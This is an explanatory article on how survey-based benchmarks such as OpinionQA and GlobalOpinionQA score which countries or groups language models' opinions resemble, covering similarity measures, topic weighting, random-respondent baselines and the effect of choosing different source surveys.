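# How the Choice, Filtering, Translation and Prior Publication of Survey Questions Shape Findings About Whose Opinions Language Models Resemble

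## How survey answers become a score for a language model

Researchers measure whose opinions a language model resembles by giving it questions from public opinion surveys and comparing its answers with people's answers. A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. The comparison may be with all adults in a country or with a group within it, such as Republicans or people over 65. Researchers score how closely the model's answers match those of each country or group, and they usually report which one has the highest score.

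Two papers worked out the procedure. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans, using a question set named OpinionQA. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) did the same for countries, using a set named GlobalOpinionQA. The models they tested are years out of date, so their figures are now only of historical interest. The scoring is still worth knowing in detail because any such comparison needs some version of it.

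### Why researchers use surveys

A researcher studying a model's opinions has to choose topics, write questions that a computer can score, and find out what people think about the same topics. Survey organisations already do all of this. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, tries out its wording in focus groups and test interviews. It often asks a question in open form first, to learn which answers people give, and then turns those answers into fixed options. With fixed options, nobody has to interpret free text from the model. Each question also comes with answers from thousands of people, which researchers need for comparison with the model's answers.

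Durmus and colleagues give much the same reasons, but they caution that survey designers wrote these questions for people, and a question that measures an attitude in a person may not measure the same thing in a model. Santurkar and colleagues note that people mostly use models in conversation, and in 2023 it was an open question whether a leaning in multiple-choice answers also appears there. They also did not want developers to treat a high score as a goal, since matching a population can mean matching its prejudices.

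### The three main source surveys

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and its source survey is the survey that its questions and human answers come from. OpinionQA uses the American Trends Panel, and GlobalOpinionQA combines Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with the World Values Survey.

The American Trends Panel covers only the United States. Pew started it in 2014 and selects its members, roughly 10,000 adults, at random rather than accepting volunteers. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, members answer online or by telephone, in English or Spanish. Pew sends out one or two surveys a month, many of them to only part of the panel. It weights the answers so that groups that respond less often still count in proportion to their share of the population.

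For the Global Attitudes surveys, Pew's staff choose the countries and develop the questionnaire, and local firms conduct the interviews. The usual target is at least 1,000 adults per country, according to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys*. The surveys began in 2002 and are now annual, though the list of countries changes. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) lists 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023. The spring 2026 survey had 42,151 respondents in 36 countries, according to *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026).

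The World Values Survey runs less often and covers more countries. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded it in 1981, and the World Values Survey Association runs it in waves about five years apart. National teams interview residents aged 18 and over, mostly face to face. The survey's data record for wave 7 gives 1,200 people as the normal effective sample, with 1,000 for countries of under two million inhabitants and at least 1,500 for very large or diverse ones. That wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and reached 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. A final update in April 2024 added interviews from India in 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* notice. Wave 8 began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page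 gives 2024 to 2026 as its planned period.

Anyone who scores a current model against wave 7 is comparing it with countries as they were in different years, some of them nearly a decade ago. American respondents answered in the spring of 2017 and British respondents in 2022.

### From a question to an answer distribution

The basic unit is an item, which consists of one survey question and its answer options. The researcher puts the item into a prompt, with a letter before each option, and has the model continue the prompt with a letter.

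Under default prompting, Durmus and colleagues gave the model the question, the answer options and the beginning of a reply that needed only a letter to complete it, without naming a country or group. Under country prompting, they added a line at the start asking how someone from a named country would answer. Default prompting shows whose answers the model's are closest to when nobody has steered it, while country prompting tests the model's picture of a country, including any stereotypes. For example, when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. Naming Russia in the prompt raised this to 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that answer, so the model greatly overstated how conservative they were on this question.

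Santurkar and colleagues steered their models towards American groups by adding one of three things to the prompt: an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever version came closest to the group's real answers. This favours the steered score somewhat, because the best of three versions is always at least as close as any one of them.

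The next step is to calculate the model's answer distribution, the share of its probability that falls on each option. Suppose the model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.24, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02 as the next piece of text. These add up to 0.40, and the other 0.60 belongs to continuations that are not answers. Dividing each figure by 0.40 gives 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. This division is harmless when the letters hold nearly all the probability, but less so when they hold little. Santurkar and colleagues found that the letters held at least 30% on average, which they judged reasonable, although it can leave more than half of the model's probability out of the result. If a company does not release the probabilities, a researcher can ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each letter.

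The human answer distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option. Santurkar and colleagues used the survey's own weights to calculate these shares. For each country where anyone answered a question, Durmus and colleagues divided the number of people who chose each option by the number who answered. They concede that a single distribution per country hides disagreements among its inhabitants.

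Santurkar and colleagues left "Refused" out of both distributions and compared refusal rates separately, because the answer does not fit on a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all". They kept middle answers such as "neither good nor bad" and placed them halfway along the scale.

### Two ways to measure similarity

With both distributions in hand, the researcher needs a number between 0 and 1 for how close they are. The papers use different measures.

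Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. It treats the options as evenly spaced steps and counts how much of one distribution has to move, and how many steps, to turn it into the other. With N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the similarity is

similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ (N − 1)).

Suppose an item has four ordered options, and 40% of people choose the first, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth, while the model puts all its probability on the first. To make the people's answers match the model's, 30% must move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps. The distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0. The largest possible distance is 3, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Santurkar and colleagues found answers this lopsided in text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single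 option.

Durmus and colleagues measure similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which depends on how far each of the two distributions departs from their average. In the example, that average is 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%. To compute each departure, one multiplies each option's share p by log₂(p/m), where m is the option's average share, and adds up the results. This gives 0.515 for the model and 0.277 for the people. The distance is the square root of the mean of these two figures, here 0.63, so the similarity is 0.37.

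So the same answers to the same item score 0.67 on one measure and 0.37 on the other. The gap comes partly from the order of the options, which affects the Wasserstein distance but not the Jensen-Shannon distance. If everyone in a country answered "a great deal", a model that always chose "a fair amount" and a model that always chose "not at all" would both score 0 on the Jensen-Shannon measure. On the Wasserstein measure, with four options, they would score 0.67 and 0. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein because it reflects this difference. When the options have no natural order, as in a list of countries, the steps between them would be arbitrary, so Jensen-Shannon is the safer choice.

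The measures can also disagree about which of two models is closer. Here are four possible models against the same 40/30/20/10 public:

| The model's answers | Wasserstein similarity | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| All on the second option | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| All on the last option | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 25% on each option | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Jensen-Shannon gives a higher score to the model that picks the most popular answer than to the one that picks the second option. Wasserstein does the reverse, because the second option lies nearer to most people's answers. In the last row, a model that spreads its probability evenly across the options scores higher on both measures than every model that gives a definite answer. A score of 0.8 therefore does not by itself show that a model has picked up anyone's opinions, and scores from the two measures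 are not comparable.

The order of the answer options seems to matter less. Both teams changed it and found that their main conclusions held.

### The average as a set of weights

A model's score for a country or group is the plain average of its similarities over all the items:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n,

where s₁ is the similarity on the first item and n is the number of items. Every item gets a weight of 1/n. Nobody has to decide how much religion should count against economics, but the formula decides it all the same, because a topic's weight is simply its share of the items. A battery, which is a block of items with the same stem and options, might cover trust in each of ten institutions. It then counts ten times as much as a single item about the existence of God.

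An invented example shows that the mix of survey questions can change which country a model appears to resemble more, even when the model's answers and the people's answers stay the same. Suppose a model's average similarity to country A is 0.80 on questions about trust and 0.60 on questions about the family, and its similarity to country B is 0.70 on trust and 0.75 on the family. If 80 out of 100 questions concern trust, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.71. If only 20 do, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.74. A scores higher than B only when more than 60% of the questions concern trust.

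The score therefore depends on both the model and the questions. It could represent the model's opinions in general only if the model were closest to the same people on every topic, and the old models were not. To test this, Santurkar and colleagues sorted their questions into topics, weighted each topic equally, and found the group that each model matched best overall. They then counted the topics on which that group was also the best match. Averaged over traits such as income, religion and ideology, it was the best match on 39% to 62% of topics across the nine models. Two OpenAI models that leaned liberal in general were closest to conservatives on religion. A survey with many more questions about religion could have made those models look much less liberal.

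The last step is to name the group that the model most resembles, which leaves out how far ahead that group is and how close it is to the model. For text-davinci-002, another of the OpenAI models, liberals scored 0.767 and moderates 0.763. The model resembled liberals most, but a modest change in the items might close a gap of 0.004. The nearest group can also be far from the model. Durmus and colleagues included an item on whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model they tested assigned a probability of about 1% to the economy, which was the choice of 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians. Americans were the nearest of these three publics, at a distance of 40 percentage points.

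The choice and handling of survey items can change the result in five ways. The source survey determines which topics come up and how many items each one gets. Filtering, in which researchers drop or rewrite items that do not suit a model, changes those proportions again. Some countries' surveys omit certain items, so two countries' scores may be averages over different questions unless the researcher uses only the common item set, the items asked in every country being compared. Translation can alter an item's meaning, so that the model receives a different question from the one in the official questionnaire, the version interviewers used in that country. Leakage, the presence of the survey's published results in the model's training data, can produce a close match simply because the model memorized those results.

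## What the best-known benchmarks ask about

A benchmark's composition is the share of its items that comes from each topic and each source survey. These shares determine how much each topic and survey counts toward the average score. In OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, the two best-known benchmarks, the shares mostly depend on how many questions Pew and the World Values Survey had asked on each subject. Beyond choosing which surveys to use, nobody set the shares with language models in mind.

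### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 items from 15 waves of the American Trends Panel, which Pew ran between April 2017 and July 2021. They chose waves that covered a broad range of topics likely to matter when people use language models. Each wave had a main subject and supplied between 67 and 139 items. Guns, race, trust in science, misinformation, privacy and economic inequality had one wave each. Gender had two, and the one on gender and leadership was the largest in the set. No wave had religion, immigration or crime as its main subject.

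Santurkar and colleagues then sorted the items by hand into 23 broad topics and 40 narrower ones, placing some items under several. The counts are very uneven, as this selection shows:

| Topic | Items | Share of the 1,498 |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to gender | 155 | 10.3% |
| News and social media | 113 | 7.5% |
| Data and privacy | 85 | 5.7% |
| Guns | 73 | 4.9% |
| Robots | 43 | 2.9% |
| Immigration | 19 | 1.3% |
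| Religion | 12 | 0.8% |
| Drones | 7 | 0.5% |
| Abortion | 4 | 0.3% |
| Justice system | 4 | 0.3% |

OpinionQA has more items about drones than about abortion, and 18 times as many about guns as about the justice system. Batteries, which ask the same question about each thing on a list, add to the imbalance. In one, Pew asked how strongly money, exercise and other factors affect a person's happiness, and each factor became a separate item.

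Each of the 60 American groups in the comparison was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

Which group a model most resembled depended on its training. Four of the nine were base models, which had learned only to predict text from the internet. They were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. The other five had further training, with human-written examples or human ratings, to make them more useful. The two newest of these, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were closest to liberals and people on high incomes. The base model davinci scored 0.801 with people whose family income was under $30,000 and 0.777 with those on $100,000 or more, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.692 and 0.708 with the same groups.

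Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models were all trained on text by much the same internet writers. They note that the workers who rated answers for an earlier OpenAI model were mostly young and college-educated. They do not claim that these workers' opinions caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who worked on its commercial models.

All these scores are averages over the whole item set, and the nearest group changed with the topic. Santurkar and colleagues define a model's consistency as the share of topics on which its overall nearest group is also the nearest. Consistency ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for the base model ada. If the nearest group varied at random from topic to topic, consistency would be about 0.25, assuming that all twelve traits, such as age and income, count equally. On religion, for example, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003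 were closest to conservatives, though not overall.

A rough calculation shows how much the shortage of religion items could have mattered. The model text-davinci-002 scored 0.767 with liberals and 0.748 with conservatives. If conservatives were ahead by 0.10 on the 12 religion items, those items would have reduced the liberals' overall lead by only 0.0008. With everything else unchanged, OpinionQA would have needed about 300 religion items to bring the two groups level. Ordinary changes in the mix of questions would therefore be unlikely to erase the liberals' lead over conservatives. Their lead over moderates was only 0.004, and on the same assumption it would have been erased by about 70 religion items, which is as many as OpinionQA has on guns.

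Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA "a probe rather than a benchmark", meant to help developers understand a model and help users spot groups that it represents badly. They also warn that a model that can imitate any group on request might deepen polarisation. Calling OpinionQA a probe is a good defence against the charge that its topics are out of proportion, because there is no correct ratio of gun questions to abortion questions, and a developer looking for failures can read the results topic by topic. The defence is weaker for the paper's main findings about which groups the models resemble, because those come from the average over all the items.

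### GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues collected 2,556 items, 2,203 (86%) from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), which reuses the items, counts 138 countries in the data, although many countries have data for only some of the items.

The items had no topic labels, so Durmus and colleagues had a language model sort them into 17 topics with names taken from the two surveys' websites. Most items ended up under "Politics and policy" or "Regions and countries". The labels are only a rough guide because the model had to pick one topic per item, and some items fit several. A question about whether China's growing economy is good for one's own country, for example, could go under "Regions and countries", "International affairs" or "Economy and work". Still, the overall pattern fits the sources, since Pew's international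 surveys deal largely with politics and with how people see other countries. The World Values Survey has more on family, gender, tolerance and trust, but it supplies only about one item in seven.

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model. Under default prompting, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers think this is probably because the model learned mostly from English text and from North Americans' feedback. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became closest to those of people in that country. Asking the questions in another language, using the model's own translations, did not have this effect.

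The default result is mainly a finding about politics and foreign countries. It might have come out differently if the two surveys had counted equally. In the following invented example, a model is closer to country A on the Pew items and closer to country B on the World Values Survey items:

| | Pew items | World Values Survey items | All items pooled | Surveys weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
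| Country A | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Country B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.725 |

The pooled score is 86% of the Pew figure plus 14% of the World Values Survey figure. Country A comes first on that score, even though country B's lead on the World Values Survey items is bigger than A's lead on the Pew items. With equal weights, B is clearly first. A stays ahead only while Pew supplies more than 79% of the items. If Durmus and colleagues had found 600 suitable items in the World Values Survey instead of 353, and B had done equally well on the new ones, B would have come first on the pooled score.

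Both weightings are flawed. Pooling lets the longer survey dominate only because it is longer. Weighting the surveys equally makes each World Values Survey item count six times as much as a Pew item, which is hard to justify if the items are equally good evidence. Weighting topics equally has a similar drawback. In OpinionQA, each abortion item would count 39 times as much as a gender item, so one odd answer could noticeably move the score. The result would also depend on whether the researcher used the 23 broad topics or the 40 narrow ones. It is safer to publish the score for each survey and topic separately, so that readers can see whether the order of the countries changes.

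Some later researchers have tried to limit the problem. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets, including OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, and took at most 500 questions from each. This stops the largest datasets from dominating, although small ones still count for less. The experiments in *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) required OpinionQA items that many different groups had answered. The items with the best coverage came mostly from two or three waves, so picking them would have unintentionally narrowed the topics. For each type of group, the paper instead uses 250 items drawn at random from all those with adequate coverage.

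The choice of questions still affects results with recent models. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models and measured how similar each respondent's answers were to each model's. They then calculated how much of the variation in similarity between respondents was explained by country of residence alone. Across all the questions that every model answered, country explained 7% to 28% of this variation, depending on the model. They repeated the analysis with just 21 questions, in which respondents say how much they resemble a person with a certain value or trait. For most of the models, country explained much less.

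Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to questions on broader issues reflect a country's political climate and media. Someone who used only the 21 questions could conclude that nationality hardly matters for most of these models, while someone who used the full set, with the same survey, respondents and models, would conclude that it matters a good deal.

### Comparing the model with a random respondent

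The items can also produce a ranking of groups when the model has no discernible opinion. A researcher can check for this by simulating a respondent that gives every option the same probability and scoring it against each group on the same items. If the groups rank in the same order as they did for the model, the items and the groups' own answers are enough to produce the ranking, so it is not evidence that the model has leanings, though it may still have them.

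On an item with four ordered options, a divided group might split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and a more united group 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. On the Wasserstein measure, the random respondent's similarity is 0.95 to the divided group and 0.65 to the united one. It appears to resemble the divided group closely only because that group has no dominant opinion. A model that always chose the first option would score 0.55 with the divided group and 0.85 with the united one. This ranking is the opposite of the random respondent's, so it does reflect the model's answers.

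Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, made this comparison for 43 models. They began with 25 questions about matters such as sex, health insurance and income from the American Community Survey, a very large annual survey by the US Census Bureau.

The researchers first found that the models' answers depended heavily on the letters in front of the options. Every model tended to choose certain letters regardless of what they stood for, and small models were especially likely to choose "A". When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models tended to choose "I". One likely reason is that English sentences often begin with "I".

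To remove such effects, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked the models each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. The base models' averaged answers were almost evenly spread on every question. They split about equally between male and female, as Americans do. They also split about equally on whether they had given birth in the past year, a question to which nearly all Americans answer "no". The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question but were still closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the population, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

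This directly affected the ranking of groups. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the more similar the models seemed to that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved on to the items of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and used the original similarity measures. Every model they tested on those items was closer to the random respondent than to any group or country.

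Their result accounts for several of the findings in OpinionQA. People on low incomes have the most evenly spread answers of any income group, as do moderates among the ideological groups and Protestants and Catholics among the religious ones. The base models seemed to resemble these groups most, and the even spread explains this without assuming that moderates or poorer people wrote more of the internet. People over 65 and widowed people have the least evenly spread answers in their categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had listed both among the groups that the models represented badly.

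For countries, the explanation is plausible but less certain. Durmus and colleagues also varied how much feedback training their model received and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries it resembled. This result would be expected if the questions largely determined the ranking of countries, although the model's earlier training on text could also have determined it. However, for some questions Anthropic's model put nearly all its probability on one option rather than spreading it evenly, which counts against the explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test that model.

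The liberal leaning of the later OpenAI models is much harder to explain in this way. A random respondent would come closest to moderates and people on low incomes, but text-davinci-003 came closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that a tendency to pick certain answer letters could have caused the shift. In their tests on the OpinionQA items, three of the largest tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct, also departed from the usual pattern until the researchers averaged over the order of the options. However, they left OpenAI's models out of the opinion survey tests because of the cost, so they did not check this explanation on the models that had produced the liberal result.

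Santurkar and colleagues' paper already contained some evidence on this point. They had repeated their analysis with the options of each question in a random order. These are the scores of the two models with liberals and moderates:

| Model | Order of options | Liberals | Moderates | Liberal lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Original | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| text-davinci-002 | Shuffled | 0.727 | 0.713 | 0.014 |
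| text-davinci-003 | Original | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.016 |
| text-davinci-003 | Shuffled | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.021 |

The liberal lead grew for both models. Each question had only one shuffled version, so this check is weaker than averaging over every order. But with shuffling, a preference for the letter A would favor liberal answers about as often as conservative ones, and it should largely cancel out over some 1,500 items. Letters are therefore unlikely to explain the liberal lead. The random respondent explains Santurkar and colleagues' findings about base models well, but explains their findings about the two later OpenAI models poorly.

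Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues want researchers to keep using surveys, but with better methods. *Large language models and surveys*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes tests that their group has since built from survey data. These tests measure how accurately a model predicts facts about people, so its predictions can be checked against real answers.

### Baselines for newer models

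One improvement is to build the random respondent into the score, as Hu and colleagues did:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ random respondent's distance).

The distance here is the share of answers that would have to move to a different option for the two distributions to match. Suppose that people answer 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%. The model's distance is 0.05 and the random respondent's is 0.20, so the model scores 75. A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. A model that put everything on the first option would score −200, despite a seemingly good 0.67 on the Wasserstein measure. The formula would require dividing by zero if people's answers were evenly split, so in practice Hu and colleagues divide by the random respondent's average distance over a whole dataset.

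Hu and colleagues applied this score to 45 models, asking each to predict the answers of a population described in the prompt. This tests knowledge about people rather than the model's own leanings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored highest at 40.8, while ten models scored below 0, meaning their predictions were worse than an even spread. Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions. The extra training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but lowered them where people are most divided. Base models, like the random respondent, therefore have an advantage with divided populations.

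Without such a baseline, a result can be hard to interpret. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was almost equally similar to each of its six closest countries, and concludes that the model reflects an average view across countries rather than that of any one country. That may be right, especially as the six countries also resemble one another. But the scores would be much the same if people in all six simply had similarly spread answers. Comparing the scores with a random respondent's would help to decide between the two explanations.

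An even spread is also a poor comparison for a model that commits to one answer. A better comparison is a respondent who picks one option at random for each question, which Santurkar and colleagues mention as a baseline. On the Wasserstein measure, this respondent is closest to groups that favour the middle of the scale. With four options, a random answer is on average one step from either middle option, but one and a half steps from either end.

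Wightman and colleagues examined a related problem, which arises when models usually pick middle answers. They asked each of ten models every question 20 times and kept the most frequent answer. They then scored an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint of the scale. On a five-point scale, the midpoint is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, while an answer at either end can be four steps away. A model that usually picks middle answers can therefore score well with almost everybody. It will also seem closer to groups and countries where people avoid extreme answers, whatever their opinions are.

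Wightman and colleagues conclude that this does not explain their main findings, such as the models' greater similarity to richer and better-educated Europeans. They make a partial exception for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which often answered at the midpoint. These two also had the highest average similarity to respondents, at 0.745 and 0.708, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 for the other eight models. Some of that similarity probably comes from their cautious answers rather than agreement with the people surveyed.

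## Whether another survey gives another answer

The European Social Survey is one alternative to the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Wightman and colleagues chose it partly because they doubted that findings from one survey would hold in general, and many other researchers had relied on the World Values Survey. The models resembled Sweden most of the countries they studied. Other researchers used the World Values Survey and found that DeepSeek-R1 was closest to the United States and Chile. The choice of survey may have caused this difference, but so may several other factors.

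A source effect occurs when the same model, scored in the same way, resembles different people because the researcher used a different survey. Let L be a model's average similarity to country A minus its average similarity to country B. If L is positive on one survey's items and negative on another's, changing the survey has reversed which country the model resembles more. If both countries' scores drop by 0.10 from one survey to the next, L stays the same, and so does the country the model resembles more.

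### What a clean test would hold fixed

Published studies that use different surveys usually also differ in their models, years, prompts and measures, and these differences can matter more than the survey items. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked five models to estimate how particular groups and countries had answered. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to a different option. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it wrote out a percentage for each option, but 0.550 when the researchers read its answer from the probabilities of the option letters. An even spread across the options would have had an error of 0.363, so GPT-4 did better than an even spread with the first method and worse with the second. With written percentages throughout, moving from American questions to international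 ones raised its error only from 0.204 to 0.279.

A test that isolates the effect of the survey would use the same model version, prompt, method of reading answers and measure for both surveys. It would compare only countries that both surveys covered, preferably with interviews from the same years, and use enough items to rule out chance. Suppose country A leads country B by 0.02 on 100 items from one survey and trails by 0.01 on 100 items from another. If the lead varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.20, each average lead has a standard error of 0.20 ÷ √100 = 0.02. The two leads differ by 0.03, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028, so the reversal could easily be due to chance. With 400 items from each survey, the standard error of the difference would be 0.014, and the reversal would be fairly good evidence that the choice of survey affects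 the result. The real uncertainty is larger because leads on items in the same battery tend to be correlated.

A researcher can roughly estimate the role of chance by splitting one survey's items into two random halves and ranking the countries on each. If the rankings from the two halves differ about as much as the rankings from the two surveys, chance alone could explain the difference between the surveys.

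Even a clean test would not show which feature of the survey mattered, because surveys differ in topics, wording and answer scales all at once. Giving each topic the same weight in both surveys would help. If a difference then disappeared, the mix of topics probably caused it. The studies of 2025 and 2026 meet only some of these conditions.

### The nearest country in the world and in Europe

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* compares eight models with 66 countries on 144 items from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. The models wrote out percentages, and the paper measured similarity using the Wasserstein distance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile. Its lowest scores were 0.786 with Egypt and 0.788 with Myanmar, and it scored only 0.817 with China. The paper suggests that the large amount of English and Spanish text online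 could explain the pattern, but this does not explain why Slovakia and Mongolia also scored unexpectedly high.

Some of these countries may have scored well because their opinions are typical. To check, the researchers averaged all the countries' answers and measured how close each country was to that average. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were closer to the average than to DeepSeek-R1, while the United States was about equally close to both. Some developed countries were closer to the model than to the average. So Chile's high rank does not show that the model resembles Chileans in particular, but the model's answers do seem to lean towards those of some developed countries.

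The same paper compares the models with waves 5, 6 and 7, using the 75 items that all three waves included. The models were closest to the most recent wave. Using the same questions for each wave separates the effect of time from the effect of topic better than comparing two different surveys does. The result also means that a current model can score lower against an old survey even if the survey's topics are well balanced.

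Wightman and colleagues used 47 questions from the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. For each model, they subtracted the average score over all respondents from each country's score, and they averaged these differences across models. Scandinavian and central European countries scored highest, and some Balkan and Baltic countries lowest. The gap between Sweden at the top and Bulgaria at the bottom was 0.09, larger than the gap between groups on any of the 15 social traits they examined, such as education, income or religion.

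The researchers tested whether Sweden did well because it has more educated or wealthier people, whose answers are generally closer to the models'. They reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same mix of 15 social traits, and the differences between countries hardly changed. Most of the gap therefore comes from something about the countries other than those traits.

Sweden's first place in one study and the United States' first place in the other are compatible, because the United States does not take part in the European Social Survey. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model's similarity is 0.90 to Canada, 0.87 to Sweden, 0.84 to Japan, 0.78 to Bulgaria and 0.75 to Egypt, whichever questions a researcher uses:

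| Countries in the survey | Nearest | Furthest |
|---|---|---|
| All five | Canada | Egypt |
| Sweden and Bulgaria only | Sweden | Bulgaria |
| Japan and Egypt only | Japan | Egypt |

The nearest country changes from row to row, although the model's similarity to each country stays the same. The change comes from which countries each survey covers, not from a source effect. A researcher with a European survey can find only a European nearest country, just as one with an American survey can find only an American nearest group. Similarly, ranking last in Europe does not make Bulgaria especially distant by world standards. Researchers can still compare two surveys by the order of the countries that both include.

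A worldwide survey can have the same problem if researchers use only part of it. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. It uses 13 countries that represent widely spoken languages, and the only European ones are Great Britain and Russia. Germany could not come first in a ranking of those 13, even though Germans answered the survey.

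Regional surveys make differences between countries easier to interpret, because questions are more likely to mean the same thing to people in neighbouring countries. Wightman and colleagues recommend repeating their analysis with Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which survey Africa and Latin America.

### Where surveys disagree about models' weak points

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) uses three Pew surveys about religion in India, East Asia, and South and Southeast Asia. It compares answers from 12 countries and territories with those of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but matched it poorly on religion, especially the views of religious minorities. Describing the respondent in the prompt or asking in a local language reduced the errors but did not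 eliminate them.

Researchers who used only the Pew items in GlobalOpinionQA, which are mostly about politics and foreign countries, could easily miss the problem with religion. Two surveys from the same organisation can therefore lead to quite different findings if they cover different topics. However, the Asian surveys cannot show whether the models are closer to Americans than to Indians or Thais, because no Americans answered them.

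Similarity to the models also differs by religion in other surveys. In the European Social Survey, the models were less similar to religious people than to non-religious people, and their similarity score for Muslims was 0.035 lower than for the average respondent. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these differences may come from questions about gender equality and about gay men and lesbians, on which the models either gave no answer or supported equal rights. If so, a survey without those questions might show a smaller gap.

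Hu and colleagues compared how well five leading models predicted the answers of particular groups and of the whole population to the same questions from five surveys. On their scale, where a perfect prediction scores 100, scores were 9.9 points lower for groups with a given level of religious practice than for the whole population, but only 1.2 points lower for men and women. Hu and colleagues had picked questions on which groups differ a lot, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, but religion still stands out from the other traits.

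The International Social Survey Programme, a yearly survey in several dozen countries that focuses on one subject at a time, gives a different result. For *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 555 questions from ten of the programme's surveys, which date from 2012 to 2021 and each cover 25 to 39 countries. They gave the model a description of a real respondent, including age, education and religion, and counted how often it picked that person's exact answer. The best models were right about 38.5% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing.

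These percentages can't be compared directly with similarities of 0.8 or 0.9, because they measure performance on a much harder task. If people's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model that estimated these shares perfectly and always chose the most popular option would be right only 40% of the time.

The raw figures also make some subjects look easier than they were, because the questions have different numbers of options. The following figures are for GPT-4o:

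| Subject | GPT-4o | Random guessing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 40.8% | 20.8% | 19.9 points |
| Citizenship | 44.3% | 25.9% | 18.4 points |
| Health | 35.3% | 21.2% | 14.1 points |
| National identity | 36.4% | 23.0% | 13.3 points |

Of the ten subjects, citizenship has the highest raw accuracy, but GPT-4o gained most over guessing on religion. This is probably because the description included the respondent's religion, which is a strong clue to answers about God or worship. Predicting what a Buddhist or an atheist will say about religion is a different task from estimating how a whole country divides on it. The finding that models do badly on religion therefore depends partly on the task, and a change of survey alone may not explain the disagreement.

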